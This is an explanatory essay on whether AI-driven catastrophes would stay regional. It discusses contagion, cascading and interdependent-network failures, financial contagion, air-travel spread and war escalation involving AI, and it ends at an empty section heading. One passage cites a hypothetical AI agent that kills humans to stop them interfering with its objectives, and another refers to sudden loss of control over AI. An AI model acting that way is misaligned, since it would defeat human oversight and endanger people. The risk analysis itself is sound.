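# Whether AI catastrophes could remain regionally contained

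## What would it mean for an AI catastrophe to stay regional?

An AI catastrophe is an event that artificial intelligence causes or worsens, and that kills very many people or destroys the systems they depend on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six commonly discussed kinds: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict.

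Writers on these risks tend to define them by size without specifying where the harm occurs. Chin's threshold is several million deaths, wherever they occur, or severe disruption of the global order. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways AI could turn out badly, puts catastrophes "on a global or national scale" into one category. Either definition can put a disaster that ruins one country in the same class as one that ruins every country, though the two are very different for whoever has to send food and engineers. Chin's "reach" category separates harm to people involved in an activity from harm to third parties, a distinction that has little to do with borders.

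### Where the event happens and where the harm falls

A region here means a country or a group of neighbouring countries. "Regional" can mean at least three things. It can describe where the event happens, such as at a dam, laboratory or battlefield inside one region. It can describe where the harm falls, counting later and indirect deaths as well as immediate ones. Or it can describe the state of everyone else, particularly whether unaffected regions can still send help and rebuild.

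An AI catastrophe could occur in one country but cause most of its deaths in others. Suppose a grain-exporting country hands control of its dams and irrigation to an AI system, and the system fails during the spring floods. Sixty thousand people die. The water also destroys most of the harvest and the main export port, and the world price of grain jumps. In importing countries, 500 million poor people eat less for a year, and the extra hunger and illness kill 150,000 of them (3 in every 10,000). Only 29 percent of the 210,000 deaths are in the country where the system failed.

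Now suppose the AI system, the dams and the flood were the same, but the importing countries had kept larger grain stores, so the price rise killed only 30,000 people abroad. Two-thirds of the 90,000 deaths would then be inside the exporting country.

A catastrophe is contained when most of its total harm, including later and indirect harm, falls inside the region where it began. By this definition, the flood is contained if grain stores abroad are full, but not if they are thin. Even with full stores, 30,000 foreigners die. An uncontained catastrophe also need not be global. With thin stores, the flood kills 210,000 people, but nearly every country still works normally and can send help.

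Disaster researchers have studied, on a smaller scale, whether outside help can come. The disaster researcher E. L. Quarantelli reserved the word "catastrophe" for cases where nearby communities cannot provide it. His essay for the Social Science Research Council, *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, compares the Mexico City earthquake of 1985 with Hurricane Hugo. The earthquake destroyed less than 2 percent of the city's housing, and people who lost their homes moved in with friends and relatives elsewhere in the metropolitan area. Hugo destroyed or heavily damaged more than 90 percent of the homes on St. Croix in the US Virgin Islands, so there was hardly anywhere on the island to move to. When Hurricane Katrina hit the small cities of southern Mississippi, they would normally have turned to New Orleans, but 80 percent of New Orleans was under water, so help had to come from further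 away. If a catastrophe disabled every region at once, no region could help the others.

That extreme is close to what governments and researchers mean by global catastrophic risk. The U.S. Code (2022) uses the term for events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and separately covers incidents that severely disrupt "an area" and may exceed the resources of the authorities there. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to disasters that kill or badly harm people all over the world, and suggests as a rough benchmark that 10 percent of humanity dies. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations disaster-risk office, uses the same 10 percent but acknowledges that it is arbitrary. Some researchers prefer 25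 percent together with severe disruption of systems such as food. For comparison, the briefing puts deaths from COVID-19 at 6 to 20 million, or around 0.1 percent of the world's population, which is about a hundredth of the 10 percent threshold.

A catastrophe could in principle pass the threshold of ten percent of humanity within one country, since that is roughly 800 million people and India and China each have more inhabitants. A better test of a global catastrophe is whether it seriously damages human well-being across most of the world.

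### How harm leaves a region

In contagion, each affected person, machine or institution can affect others in the same way. An epidemic is the clearest example, since every infected traveller can start a new chain of infections on arrival. Airlines carried 2 billion passengers in 2000 and 4 billion in 2019, and Arnscheidt and colleagues cite this traffic as one way a local outbreak can become a pandemic.

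A knock-on loss is harm to those who depended on whatever the disaster destroyed or blocked. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal, which cost billions of dollars in lost trade, much of it far from Egypt. Such losses differ from contagion because a blocked canal does not go on to block other canals.

A common-cause failure happens in many places at once because they share a component or a flaw, not because the failure spreads between them. If hospitals in twenty countries ran the same diagnostic AI model and an update corrupted it, they would all fail on the same morning, and cutting the connections between them would not prevent this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures can become correlated in this way when essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure.

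Some events cause worldwide damage from the start, so nobody has a chance to contain them in one region. A large enough asteroid, for example, throws up dust that spreads around the planet and dims the sun everywhere.

The routes should be kept apart because they call for different barriers, and a barrier against one can open another. Closing a border to travellers may slow an epidemic, but closing it to grain exports during a food-price shock usually drives prices up further, as Arnscheidt and colleagues point out, and so adds to the knock-on loss abroad. Neither closure helps against a flaw that every country has already installed. Using a variety of suppliers, designs and crops does help. Arnscheidt and colleagues count the loss of variety among three trends that make the world more vulnerable, along with growing interconnection and growing dependence on technology that no single person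 fully understands. Food shows all three trends, since a few staple grains, large companies and producing countries supply much of the world, and most people now depend on industrial farming to stay alive.

AI could widen these routes. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes AI systems as "hyper-connectors" that join previously separate domains, so a failure could move quickly through a food system that relies on AI for irrigation, pest control or logistics. It also raises the possibility that several AI systems interact to produce failures that none would produce alone. RAND, the American policy research organisation, considers adverse futures in which AI incidents spread through infrastructure, supply chains, information systems or labour markets. These cases are hypothetical, and planners can use them to decide where to look but not to estimate how often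 such spread would happen. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explores the possibility that harm builds up slowly from many smaller AI harms that aggravate each other.

### What a claim of global spread has to show

The claim that an AI catastrophe would go global has several parts, which three groups of researchers have tried to separate. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) classifies risks by three things: which critical system breaks, how the failure spreads around the world, and how people fail to prevent or soften it. It defines a critical system as one whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. In its asteroid example, the critical system is food production, a dust cloud spreads the failure, and people can't prevent it because they have no technology to deflect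 the asteroid.

In this scheme, whether a catastrophe stays regional depends mostly on the spread mechanism. A regional crop failure damages a critical system but, in their judgement, falls far short of a global catastrophic risk. They cite the Fukushima Dai'ichi nuclear accident as a many-sided but local disaster. Prevention failed badly there, partly because the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it, but a failure of prevention does not by itself spread harm to most of humanity. The scheme is good for identifying a missing step like this. It is less useful once every step is filled in, because it doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Weaponised AI is one of its eight hypothetical scenarios, alongside asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war.

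Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, organise the problem by time. They divide the path to extinction into an origin, a scaling phase and an endgame, and match each with a defence: prevention before the catastrophe, response while it is growing, and resilience once it is global. The probability p that a given risk ends in extinction is then

p = c × g × e

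Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. The term g is the most relevant to whether a catastrophe stays regional. If c were 10 percent and g 20 percent (invented values), the chance of a global catastrophe would be 2 percent, and halving g would reduce it to 1 percent. But g is an imperfect measure of containment, because a lot of harm can spread beyond a region without becoming global, as in the flood example.

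The size of g depends on how damage grows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a risk "large" if it does worldwide damage before anyone can respond, and they put g close to 1 for a big asteroid. A "leverage" risk grows by a huge factor in very few steps, usually through something people built to concentrate power or control. Nuclear war is the standard example, because a few people in a chain of command can start it. A "cascading" risk, such as an epidemic, grows through many moderate steps, which gives people the most chances to stop it. They lose those chances if the danger stays hidden for long, moves too fast, or destroys the trust and communication that cooperation needs.

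Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that emerges from unforeseen rapid learning and kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They class it as a leverage risk if a single algorithmic improvement sets it off, but allow that it could instead be a rapid cascade. The distinction matters for containment because a cascade leaves moments when somebody might cut off a network or a country, while a single jump leaves almost none. They also point out that a regional war that never escalates can still damage international cooperation, and with it the defences against the next risk. A count of deaths would miss this harm.

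Sienicki and Sienicki wrote their analysis, dated October 2026, about AI from the start. They begin with a local disruption, E₀, and follow it through a chain:

E₀ → E₁ → E₂ → … → Eₙ

Each arrow means that one step may affect the likelihood or severity of the next, and the chain can branch, stop or reverse. Feedback makes the chain harder to stop because later damage hinders the repair of earlier damage. For example, a communications failure slows emergency teams, and their delay prolongs the failure. Loss of coordination also makes the chain harder to stop, because a society that still has equipment and expertise can no longer get them to where people need them.

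Sienicki and Sienicki's most useful contribution is a warning: "Interconnection alone does not establish that propagation will occur." Electricity supports communications and communications support finance, but whether a failure in one brings down the others depends on operating conditions and available alternatives. Someone who predicts spread therefore has to identify the dependency that carries the harm and explain why redundancy, other suppliers, independent operators or emergency procedures would not interrupt it. Someone who expects these barriers to contain the harm must likewise show that they would work. A backup helps only if it works under the conditions that caused the original failure, and several backups that rely on one communications network may all fail if that network does. Sienicki and Sienicki set out what each prediction would have to prove, but they do not estimate probabilities.

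The invented flood would meet few of the requirements on that list. Importers' dependence on the exporter explains only one causal link, from the lost harvest to hunger abroad. A claim of global catastrophe would need further links, perhaps from hunger to governments falling and then to other ports closing. It would also need to explain why grain stores, other exporters and food aid failed at each step.

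### Two opening positions

Many people think an interconnected world turns local disasters into global ones. *From Regions to the World* (Davies, 2024) makes a historical case for this view. For most of history the world held several civilisations with limited exchange between them, and one could collapse while others carried on. Over the past two and a half centuries, trade, finance, travel and communication have joined them into a single system, and Davies regards the years from 1914 to 1945 as a global crisis of that system. No part of the world can escape such a crisis or solve it alone. Davies expects global crises to be less likely than the earlier crises of single civilisations but much more severe, and thinks recovery from an outright collapse would be unlikely.

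Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Similarly, trade lets a region with a bad harvest buy food elsewhere, but it can also spread a large enough failure to everyone.

One could instead start from the view that most disasters in history stayed local, which much of Davies's own evidence supports. The breakdown of Classic Maya civilisation in the eighth and ninth centuries and the Late Bronze Age collapse in the eastern Mediterranean and the Middle East were both confined to limited areas. Even in the seventeenth century, when a colder climate helped bring on crises in Europe and China at the same time, Davies sees separate crises with a common cause. Using a survey, a literature review and consultations,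 Stauffer and colleagues identified only 10 of 302 catalogued hazards as able to escalate globally, including deadly pandemics, nuclear agents, infrastructure disruption and international armed conflict. This assessment rests on expert judgement, and the catalogue had no entry for AI. The briefing treats AI, like climate change, as a process that could create or amplify other hazards.

Past catastrophes were also less local than Davies's argument suggests, because Davies asks whether a single system was in crisis, not where people died. The Black Death, which Davies traces to an outbreak in China in 1323, reached Europe in 1347 and killed about 40 percent of Europe's population in four years. Measured by deaths, it was not contained. It spread centuries before a world economy existed, so contagion can spread even between weakly connected regions.

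Otherwise the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Most disasters are small, and connection mostly helps in small ones. According to a Utah State University article on Joseph Tainter, who wrote *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, global connection lets people support neighbours in crisis or exposes them to total global collapse. A long run of local disasters is therefore weak evidence about a very large one. The ladders are also not evidence that any particular AI disaster would be large enough to bring them down.

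## When does a local failure spread, and when does it die out?

Whether connection protects a region or exposes it depends on how failure spreads. The simplest model of this is a branching process, in which each case, such as an infected person, a compromised computer or a failed bank, causes some number of new cases. The average number of new cases per case is the reproduction number, R.

### Below and above one

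Start with a single case. On average it causes R new cases, those cause R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

An R of 0.5 gives an average outbreak of 2 cases, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. All of these outbreaks end without becoming global. But raising R from 0.9 to 0.99, a change that would be hard to detect in real data, makes the average outbreak ten times as large.

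When R is above 1, the expected total has no limit, but a single introduction can still fizzle out because the first few cases happen to infect nobody. Let q be the chance that the whole line of cases from one introduction dies out. For that to happen, every line that the first case starts must die out too. If the number of new cases per case follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events with a fixed average, this gives

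q = e^(−R(1 − q))

If each infected person infects two others on average (R = 2), the chance q that the line of infections from one traveller dies out is about 20 percent. If five infected travellers arrive separately, the chance that all five lines die out is 0.203⁵, or about 0.03 percent. So the fact that one line died out is poor evidence that a country is safe.

Luck matters more when a few cases cause most of the spread. Suppose R is still 2, but the number of people each case infects follows a geometric distribution, so more people infect nobody and a few infect many. Any one line of infection then dies out half the time, and all five die out about 3 percent of the time.

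The same arithmetic applies to regions as well as people. Suppose an outbreak reaches 10,000 cases in one region before it ends, and each case has a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting an outbreak in another region. Each affected region passes the outbreak to 0.5 others on average, so the expected total is two regions, including the first. If slower responses let each outbreak reach 60,000 cases, each region passes it to three others on average. The disease could then spread worldwide even though every region eventually stopped its own outbreak.

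### What a partial barrier buys

Most barriers leak. Suppose a barrier stops a fraction c of the cases that a region would export, while cases inside the region double every T days. The flow through the barrier is 1 − c times what it would otherwise be. It reaches the original level once the outbreak at the source has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − c), so the barrier delays arrival by about

T × log₂(1/(1 − c))

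where log₂ counts the number of doublings. With a doubling time of five days, a 50 percent cut buys 5 days, a 90 percent cut about 17 and a 99 percent cut about 33. Stopping nine-tenths of whatever still leaks buys another 17 days each time.

This formula assumes steady exponential growth at the source. If people there bring the outbreak under control, a barrier can prevent spread altogether. Suppose the source would export an average of 50 infected travellers before its outbreak ended, and R at the destination is 2. A 90 percent barrier would let through 5 on average, with only about a 2 percent chance that none of them starts a lasting outbreak. A 99 percent barrier would let through an average of 0.5, raising that chance to about 67 percent. Barriers and control at the source are therefore much more effective when combined.

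The delay also shrinks with the doubling time. Against a computer worm that doubles every ten minutes, a 99 percent barrier buys 66 minutes.

### Failures that need more than one push

In a branching process, each exposure has its effect independently of the others, but many institutions respond to the combined effect of several. A manufacturer, for example, may cope with losing one supplier but stop production after losing three. Watts (2002) studied failures of this kind in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*.

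Watts's network consists of randomly linked nodes, which could stand for people, firms or machines. Each node fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. If this threshold is 18 percent, a node with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 percent. A node with six neighbours withstands one failure, because one in six is about 17 percent. Watts calls the first kind of node vulnerable and the second stable.

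When one node fails, its vulnerable neighbours fail, then their vulnerable neighbours, and so on. For the cascade to become global, the vulnerable nodes must form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network. Once that cluster has failed, many stable nodes have several failed neighbours at once, and they fail too. In Watts's simulations, the cascade then spread to nearly every node that had any connection to it.

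Global cascades happen in networks with an intermediate number of links per node. If a network has fewer than about one link per node, it's in pieces, and a cascade can't spread beyond the piece where it starts. Hardly any node is vulnerable to a single failure when each has many links. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, contrasts these cascades with ordinary contagion, where extra links only make it easier for a disease to spread globally.

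The upper end of the range is more worrying. Almost every failure there dies out quickly, but the rare one that reaches the vulnerable cluster brings down practically the entire network. In 1,000 trials with about six neighbours per node, Watts saw only one global cascade, and the failure that started it looked no different from the other 999, so an engineer judging the network by its record would consider it very stable.

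Watts's mathematics applies to a very large, sparse, random network and a tiny initial failure, and Watts acknowledges that most real networks are not realistically represented by random ones. The boundary between conditions that allow global cascades and those that don't is also less sharp than the theory suggests. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports simulations with 10,000 nodes in which global cascades occurred well inside the region the theory treats as safe, because failures could jump between vulnerable clusters. The model also leaves out recovery, since *Control of cascading failures using protective measures* points out that a node that has changed state can never change back. Watts also had too little data on real cascades to tell which systems, if any, behave like the model near its upper limit.

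### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out what this mutual dependence does to a failure. *Nature* published the work in 2010. In their model every power station depends on one computer and every computer on one power station. The failure proceeds in stages:

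1. Some power stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them fail too.
2. The power grid breaks into pieces. Only stations in the largest piece keep working, and the others fail along with their computers.
3. The loss of these computers breaks the communication network into pieces. Computers outside its largest piece fail, and so do their power stations.
4. The grid breaks up further, and the damage goes back and forth until a stage causes no new failures or nothing is left.

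Let k be the average number of links per node within each network. A single random network keeps a large working core as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure. For two interdependent networks, this threshold is about 2.46/k. When k is 4, the single network can lose up to 75 percent of its nodes at random before the core disappears, while the pair can lose only about 39 percent.

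The interdependent pair also collapses suddenly, whereas a single network's working core shrinks gradually towards nothing as the network approaches its limit. Just before the pair reaches its limit, about 31 percent of its nodes still work, but a slightly larger initial failure leaves practically none working. An operator watching the damage increase would get little warning.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few highly connected nodes, which help a single network survive random failures, make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. A highly connected node in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and it fails when that node fails.

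These results depend heavily on the assumption that no node can work without its partner. That assumption is false for a data centre with a diesel generator, or a power station that staff can run by hand. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) cites follow-up work by Parshani, Buldyrev and colleagues in which weaker dependence between the networks made the collapse gradual instead of sudden. The model is therefore better evidence for the value of backups than for the fragility of real power grids, which already have many backups.

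### Dense links and large losses

The earlier comparison with 100 ladders tied together didn't cover how big a shock has to be before the ties do more harm than good. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) derives an answer for banks.

In their model, each of n banks earns an amount a in normal times. Before it can repay other banks it must pay v to claimants who come first, such as depositors, employees and the tax authorities. That leaves a − v to spare. Then one bank suffers a loss. If the banks owe each other enough for trouble to spread at all, the outcome depends on whether the loss exceeds

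n × (a − v)

which is the spare money of all the banks together.

Suppose there are ten banks, each of which earns 200, owes 190 to first claimants and owes 100 to other banks. Together they have 100 to spare. Applying the model's rules to three ways of arranging the debts gives these results:

| Who owes whom | Banks that fail after a loss of 80 | Banks that fail after a loss of 120 |
|---|---|---|
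| A ring, where each bank owes everything to the next | 7 | 10 |
| A dense network, where each bank owes all nine others equally | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, dense inside | 5 | 5 |

A bank that loses 80 uses its own spare 10 and falls 70 short. In the dense network, its nine creditors split the 70, so each loses less than 8 and can cover it with its own spare 10. In the ring, the next bank bears all 70. It covers 10, passes on 60 and fails, and the process repeats until the loss runs out. If the first bank loses 120 instead, the shortfall is 110, or more than 12 for each creditor in the dense network. None can cover that, so all ten banks fail.

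Separate groups do worse than the dense network against the smaller loss and better against the larger one, but they contain the larger loss by leaving more of it with the people closest to the failure. Depositors and other first claimants at the bank hit by the loss lose 20 in the dense network and 70 with two groups, because five banks no longer contribute.

Acemoglu and colleagues also model losses at several banks at once. With p such banks, the limit for each loss falls to n(a − v)/p. If five of the ten banks used the same flawed AI trading system, a loss of just over 20 at each would bring down all ten. A common-cause failure can thus bring down a dense network through losses that it would easily absorb one at a time.

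The switch from safe to fragile depends on banks passing on no losses until their spare money runs out and they default. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in networks where firms pass on shocks in simple proportion, as in some models of production, the ring is as stable as any other arrangement in which all members have equal links. The finding doesn't automatically carry over to factories or food supply. The model also leaves out central bank lending to troubled banks, so real financial systems can have a higher limit than the formula gives.

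### Distance measured in passengers

None of these models gives a date of arrival. Brockmann and Helbing (2013), in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, found a way to predict one for diseases that travel by air. They replace miles with an "effective distance" that depends on where passengers go. If a fraction P of the travellers who leave one place go to another, the effective distance between the two is

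d = 1 − log P

More traffic means a shorter distance. With natural logarithms, a destination that receives 10 percent of the departing travellers is at distance 3.3, and one that receives 0.1 percent is at 7.9. The distances of a journey's legs add up, so two legs of 10 percent each come to 6.6. A disease would therefore probably reach the 0.1 percent destination through a busy hub before it arrived on a direct flight.

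Brockmann and Helbing simulated an epidemic that started in Hong Kong and spread through 4,069 airports with 25,453 direct connections. Distance in miles explained 34 percent of the variation in arrival times, while effective distance explained 97 percent. In the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, distance in miles from Mexico explained only about 4 percent of the variation in arrival dates across countries. Effective distance had a clear linear relationship with arrival dates in both that pandemic and the 2003 SARS epidemic, though with more scatter than in the simulation.

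Effective distance can be calculated without knowing anything about the disease. How infectious the disease is affects how fast it spreads overall, but not the order in which it reaches different places. If it takes 30 days to reach a country at effective distance 5, it should reach a country at distance 10 after about 60. Public health officials could use effective distance early in an outbreak, when they know little about the disease.

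The method has worked for goods as well as passengers. Brockmann and Helbing applied it to a 2011 outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli* in Germany, using a model of food shipments between 412 districts. Investigators had traced the outbreak to contaminated sprouts from a farm in the district of Uelzen. For most of the period, the method also identified Uelzen as the most likely source, although several other districts scored nearly as well.

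Effective distance matters for containment because a faraway country with a busy air route to an outbreak may be at more risk than a neighbouring one. But the formula only predicts when a disease will arrive, assuming it keeps spreading, and not whether a response will stop it. Brockmann and Helbing acknowledge that their model leaves out measures against the disease.

The formula also suits ordinary contagion better than threshold cascades. *Topological data analysis of contagion maps for examining spreading processes on networks* (2014) found that the pattern of spread in Watts's model changes a lot with the threshold. Forecasters would therefore need to know how much each firm or government can withstand to predict the order in which they would fail, and traffic data don't include that.

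### Do global networks breed global disasters?

In *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013), Helbing used results like these to argue that the modern world is heading for disasters it can't control. The paper's main claim is that many catastrophes come from the way people have connected their systems, not from bad luck or an unusual outside shock. Four trends make matters worse: systems get larger, managers cut reserves to save money, networks become denser, and innovation moves faster than anyone's understanding of it. Helbing uses the term "hyper-risks" for the dangers that arise when different kinds of networks, such as finance, energy and communications, depend on one another.

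According to Helbing, the danger point comes when damage spreads faster than people can repair it. One of the article's simulations illustrates this with 2,500 nodes on a grid. Most nodes have four neighbours, and a few have an extra link to a distant node. In each time step, an infected node has an 8 percent chance of infecting a given neighbour and a 40 percent chance of recovering. Each healthy node earns 1 unit of money per step, each recovery costs 80 units, and recovery stops when the money runs out.

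An infected node has a 40 percent chance of recovering at each step, so recovery takes 2.5 steps on average. With four neighbours and an 8 percent chance of infecting each one per step, the branching process has an R of at most about 0.8, so each outbreak would die out without the long-distance links. Those links raise R. A fully healthy grid earns enough for about 31 recoveries per step, but every infection reduces that income and adds to the cost of recovery. Once the budget is gone, infected nodes stay infected and keep infecting others, and the infection spreads explosively. Helbing concludes that responders should put their greatest effort into stopping a cascade at the very beginning, when the problem may not yet look serious.

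When networks begin to fail, people repair equipment, find other suppliers, stay at home during epidemics and lend to banks in trouble. Watts's model and that of Buldyrev and colleagues leave out these responses, and both would probably predict fewer global cascades if they included them. One of Helbing's own examples supports this objection. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when computers were already carrying out most financial trades, nearly $1 trillion in market value disappeared within minutes, and then the markets recovered.

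Helbing's simulation does include repair, however, so the objection is weaker against it. It doesn't include outside help, since every node that could pay for repairs is inside the same grid. That is too pessimistic for a regional disaster, because other regions can send money and crews, but about right for a disaster that has already damaged most regions.

Human responses can also speed up a failure. Depositors who hear that a bank is in trouble withdraw their money and may cause the collapse they feared. Arnscheidt and colleagues distinguish stabilising feedbacks, which dampen a disturbance, from destabilising ones, which amplify it. People contribute to both kinds, and the balance can change during a crisis. A model that leaves out human responses could therefore understate or overstate the spread, though overstating it seems more likely for slow and visible failures.

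Helbing shows convincingly that a connected system can pass a point beyond which repair no longer keeps up with the damage. Neither the simulation nor the list of trends establishes the much stronger claim that the real world is near such a point. Helbing only asks whether humans have built a "global time bomb".

### Modules, spare capacity and speed

In real systems, whether a failure spreads depends mostly on how modular the system is, how much spare capacity it has, and how quickly people respond.

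A module is a part of a network with many links inside it and few to the rest. The two groups of five banks are modules, and so are regions that trade mostly within themselves. Modules contain a failure well if it starts in one of them, but badly if it starts in several. *Dynamics on Modular Networks with Heterogeneous Correlations* (2012) simulated Watts's cascades in a network with two modules, where 0.1 percent of nodes, chosen at random from the whole network, were active at the start. In one case, the cascade spread through both modules. If institutions in every region had installed the same faulty AI model, it would start failures in the same scattered way.

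In the models, spare capacity is the banks' surplus and Helbing's repair budget. The protection it gives can drop sharply, because a system with slightly too little may behave very differently from one with just enough. Spare capacity also has to be where the damage is, since grain in a distant warehouse doesn't help if the ships can't sail.

How much a fast response matters depends on the doubling time. If cases double every three days and measures take nine days to work, the outbreak grows eightfold in the meantime. If a computer worm doubles every ten minutes and its victims take an hour to disconnect, it grows 64-fold. With good preparation, human officials can manage a response that takes days, but when a worm doubles every ten minutes, disconnection probably has to be automatic. Where even that would be too slow, Helbing suggests building in weak points that break first, as a fuse does,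 and placing them where a break would do little damage.

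## Would a war fought or started with AI stay in its region?

A war usually spreads to a new country because that country's government chooses to join or another government chooses to attack it, whereas computer worms and bank failures spread without anyone deciding that they should. Wars can therefore stay small for political reasons, even where trade and travel tie the region closely to the rest of the world. But even if the fighting never leaves its region, a war can fail to be contained because it harms people whose governments never join it. It may cut off their trade, as the 2026 Iran war did, and if nuclear weapons set cities on fire, the smoke may ruin harvests on other continents.

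### How often outside states join

The Correlates of War project, which keeps the most widely used list of wars, counts 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Well over half involved only two states. More than a third involved three or more, but some of these, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, began with a coalition already in place, so the share that other states joined after the start is smaller.

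*Endogenous Information and Inter-state War Expansion* (Liebel, 2012) reports that research on why outside states join a war has mostly pointed to their military strength, their distance from the fighting and their alliances. Rivalry also matters, since major powers tend to draw one another in. *Alliances as a Necessary Condition of Multiparty Wars* (Vasquez and Rundlett, 2016) examines every interstate war from 1816 to 2007 to see whether alliances came before it. According to Peace Science Digest's summary, it concludes that large wars would not occur without alliances.

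Even if a war needs alliances to spread, their existence can be a poor predictor of whether it will. Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982 without any of its NATO allies joining the fighting, and an alliance may also deter an attack. But each country that joins a war can bring in others, so war has something like a reproduction number, the average number of further countries that each participant brings in. Most wars never gain a third participant, so this number is normally well below 1, but in 1914 it was not. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain were all at war.

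### Do wars have a natural ceiling?

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, wrote *Only the Dead* (2019) in response to Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which argued that violence has declined. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Braumoeller said he tested three meanings of "decline of war" on two centuries of data. Only the rate at which states started conflicts showed a decline, falling by more than half at the end of the Cold War. He found nothing hopeful to say about how large wars can become, and told Ohio State's Mershon Center that the process of escalation that led to both world wars is still in place.

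The argument that wars have no natural ceiling rests on a pattern called Richardson's Law. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, give its curve for interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. If a war has already passed that size, the curve puts the chance that it grows to at least m times its current size at about

m^(−0.53)

Under the formula, a war has about a 30 percent chance of growing tenfold whether it has killed ten thousand people or a million, so further growth doesn't get harder as a war gets larger. The formula also fits the past fairly well. About half of the 95 wars passed the threshold, and it predicts that roughly one of those would match the 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War.

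Clauset and colleagues also compared each year's battle deaths with those of the year before. A tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as a fall of the same size. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, while interstate wars remained at risk of growing, though the yearly data cover only 22 interstate wars.

These results are more about how large wars get than how far they spread. The Chinese civil war, for example, killed over a million people in battle after 1946, nearly all of them in China.

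Michael Spagat, of Royal Holloway, University of London, accepts that the number of conflicts states start has not fallen steadily since 1816, but thinks Braumoeller's evidence on the size of wars is weak. Several papers have found a break in the pattern around 1950. Braumoeller also extends his curve for war sizes to wars a hundred or a thousand times larger than any in the data. Other curves fit the wars since 1945 about as well but give very different odds of larger ones, so the forecast depends largely on which curve is chosen.

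Pinker objected in National Geographic that Braumoeller treated every use of force as about equally likely to escalate. The United States ran far less risk of escalation when it fired cruise missiles into Sudan in 1998 than when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Braumoeller thought a similar criticism from Pinker was fair, and changed the analysis to count only cases where the other side fought back.

In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, Reiter (2020) agrees that interstate wars have not become rarer but thinks governments have better tools for preventing them, including mediation, trade and deterrence. Reiter's evidence included 17 years with almost no interstate war, a run that Russia ended by invading Ukraine in 2022. The longer record doesn't settle whether these tools work because, according to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), peace efforts since 1945 have not yet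 changed the statistics enough to tell.

The record of past wars gives no reason to expect a regional war to stop growing at some safe size. It is much weaker evidence about wars larger than any yet fought, and it cannot include the effects of AI.

### How AI could change the odds

One worry is that AI could speed up the fighting. If one side's AI system picks targets in seconds, the other side has a reason to let its own system respond without waiting for a person. Leaders then lose the hours they might have used to consult allies or ask a rival what had happened.

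Mistaken warnings of attack are an older danger. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system, which used no AI in the modern sense, mistook reflected sunlight for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he doubted a real attack would begin with so few. An AI warning system could help by checking more sensors against one another. But it would have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, and an officer with ten minutes to decide might trust it too much.

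Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). Such a promise rules out an automatic launch, but a person could still order a launch based on a bad warning or bad advice.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) judged it unlikely in the near term that autonomous weapons could kill at least a million people across several regions, because of cost and limited production. Production is less of an obstacle now. By 2025 Ukraine and Russia were each building millions of drones, although human pilots steered most of them. Cheap autonomous weapons could also affect whether a war spreads. A government that can send machines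 instead of soldiers may find it easier to join another country's war, and also to leave it, since it would have no dead soldiers to avenge.

Maas and colleagues see a much greater risk where AI affects the use of nuclear weapons. Some satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If one side used AI tools to break into such a network during a conventional war, the other might not be able to tell whether the target was its tanks or its nuclear missiles. It might then fire the missiles while it still could. A war could even start over AI, if one state sabotaged another's AI project.

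### Language models in charge of a crisis

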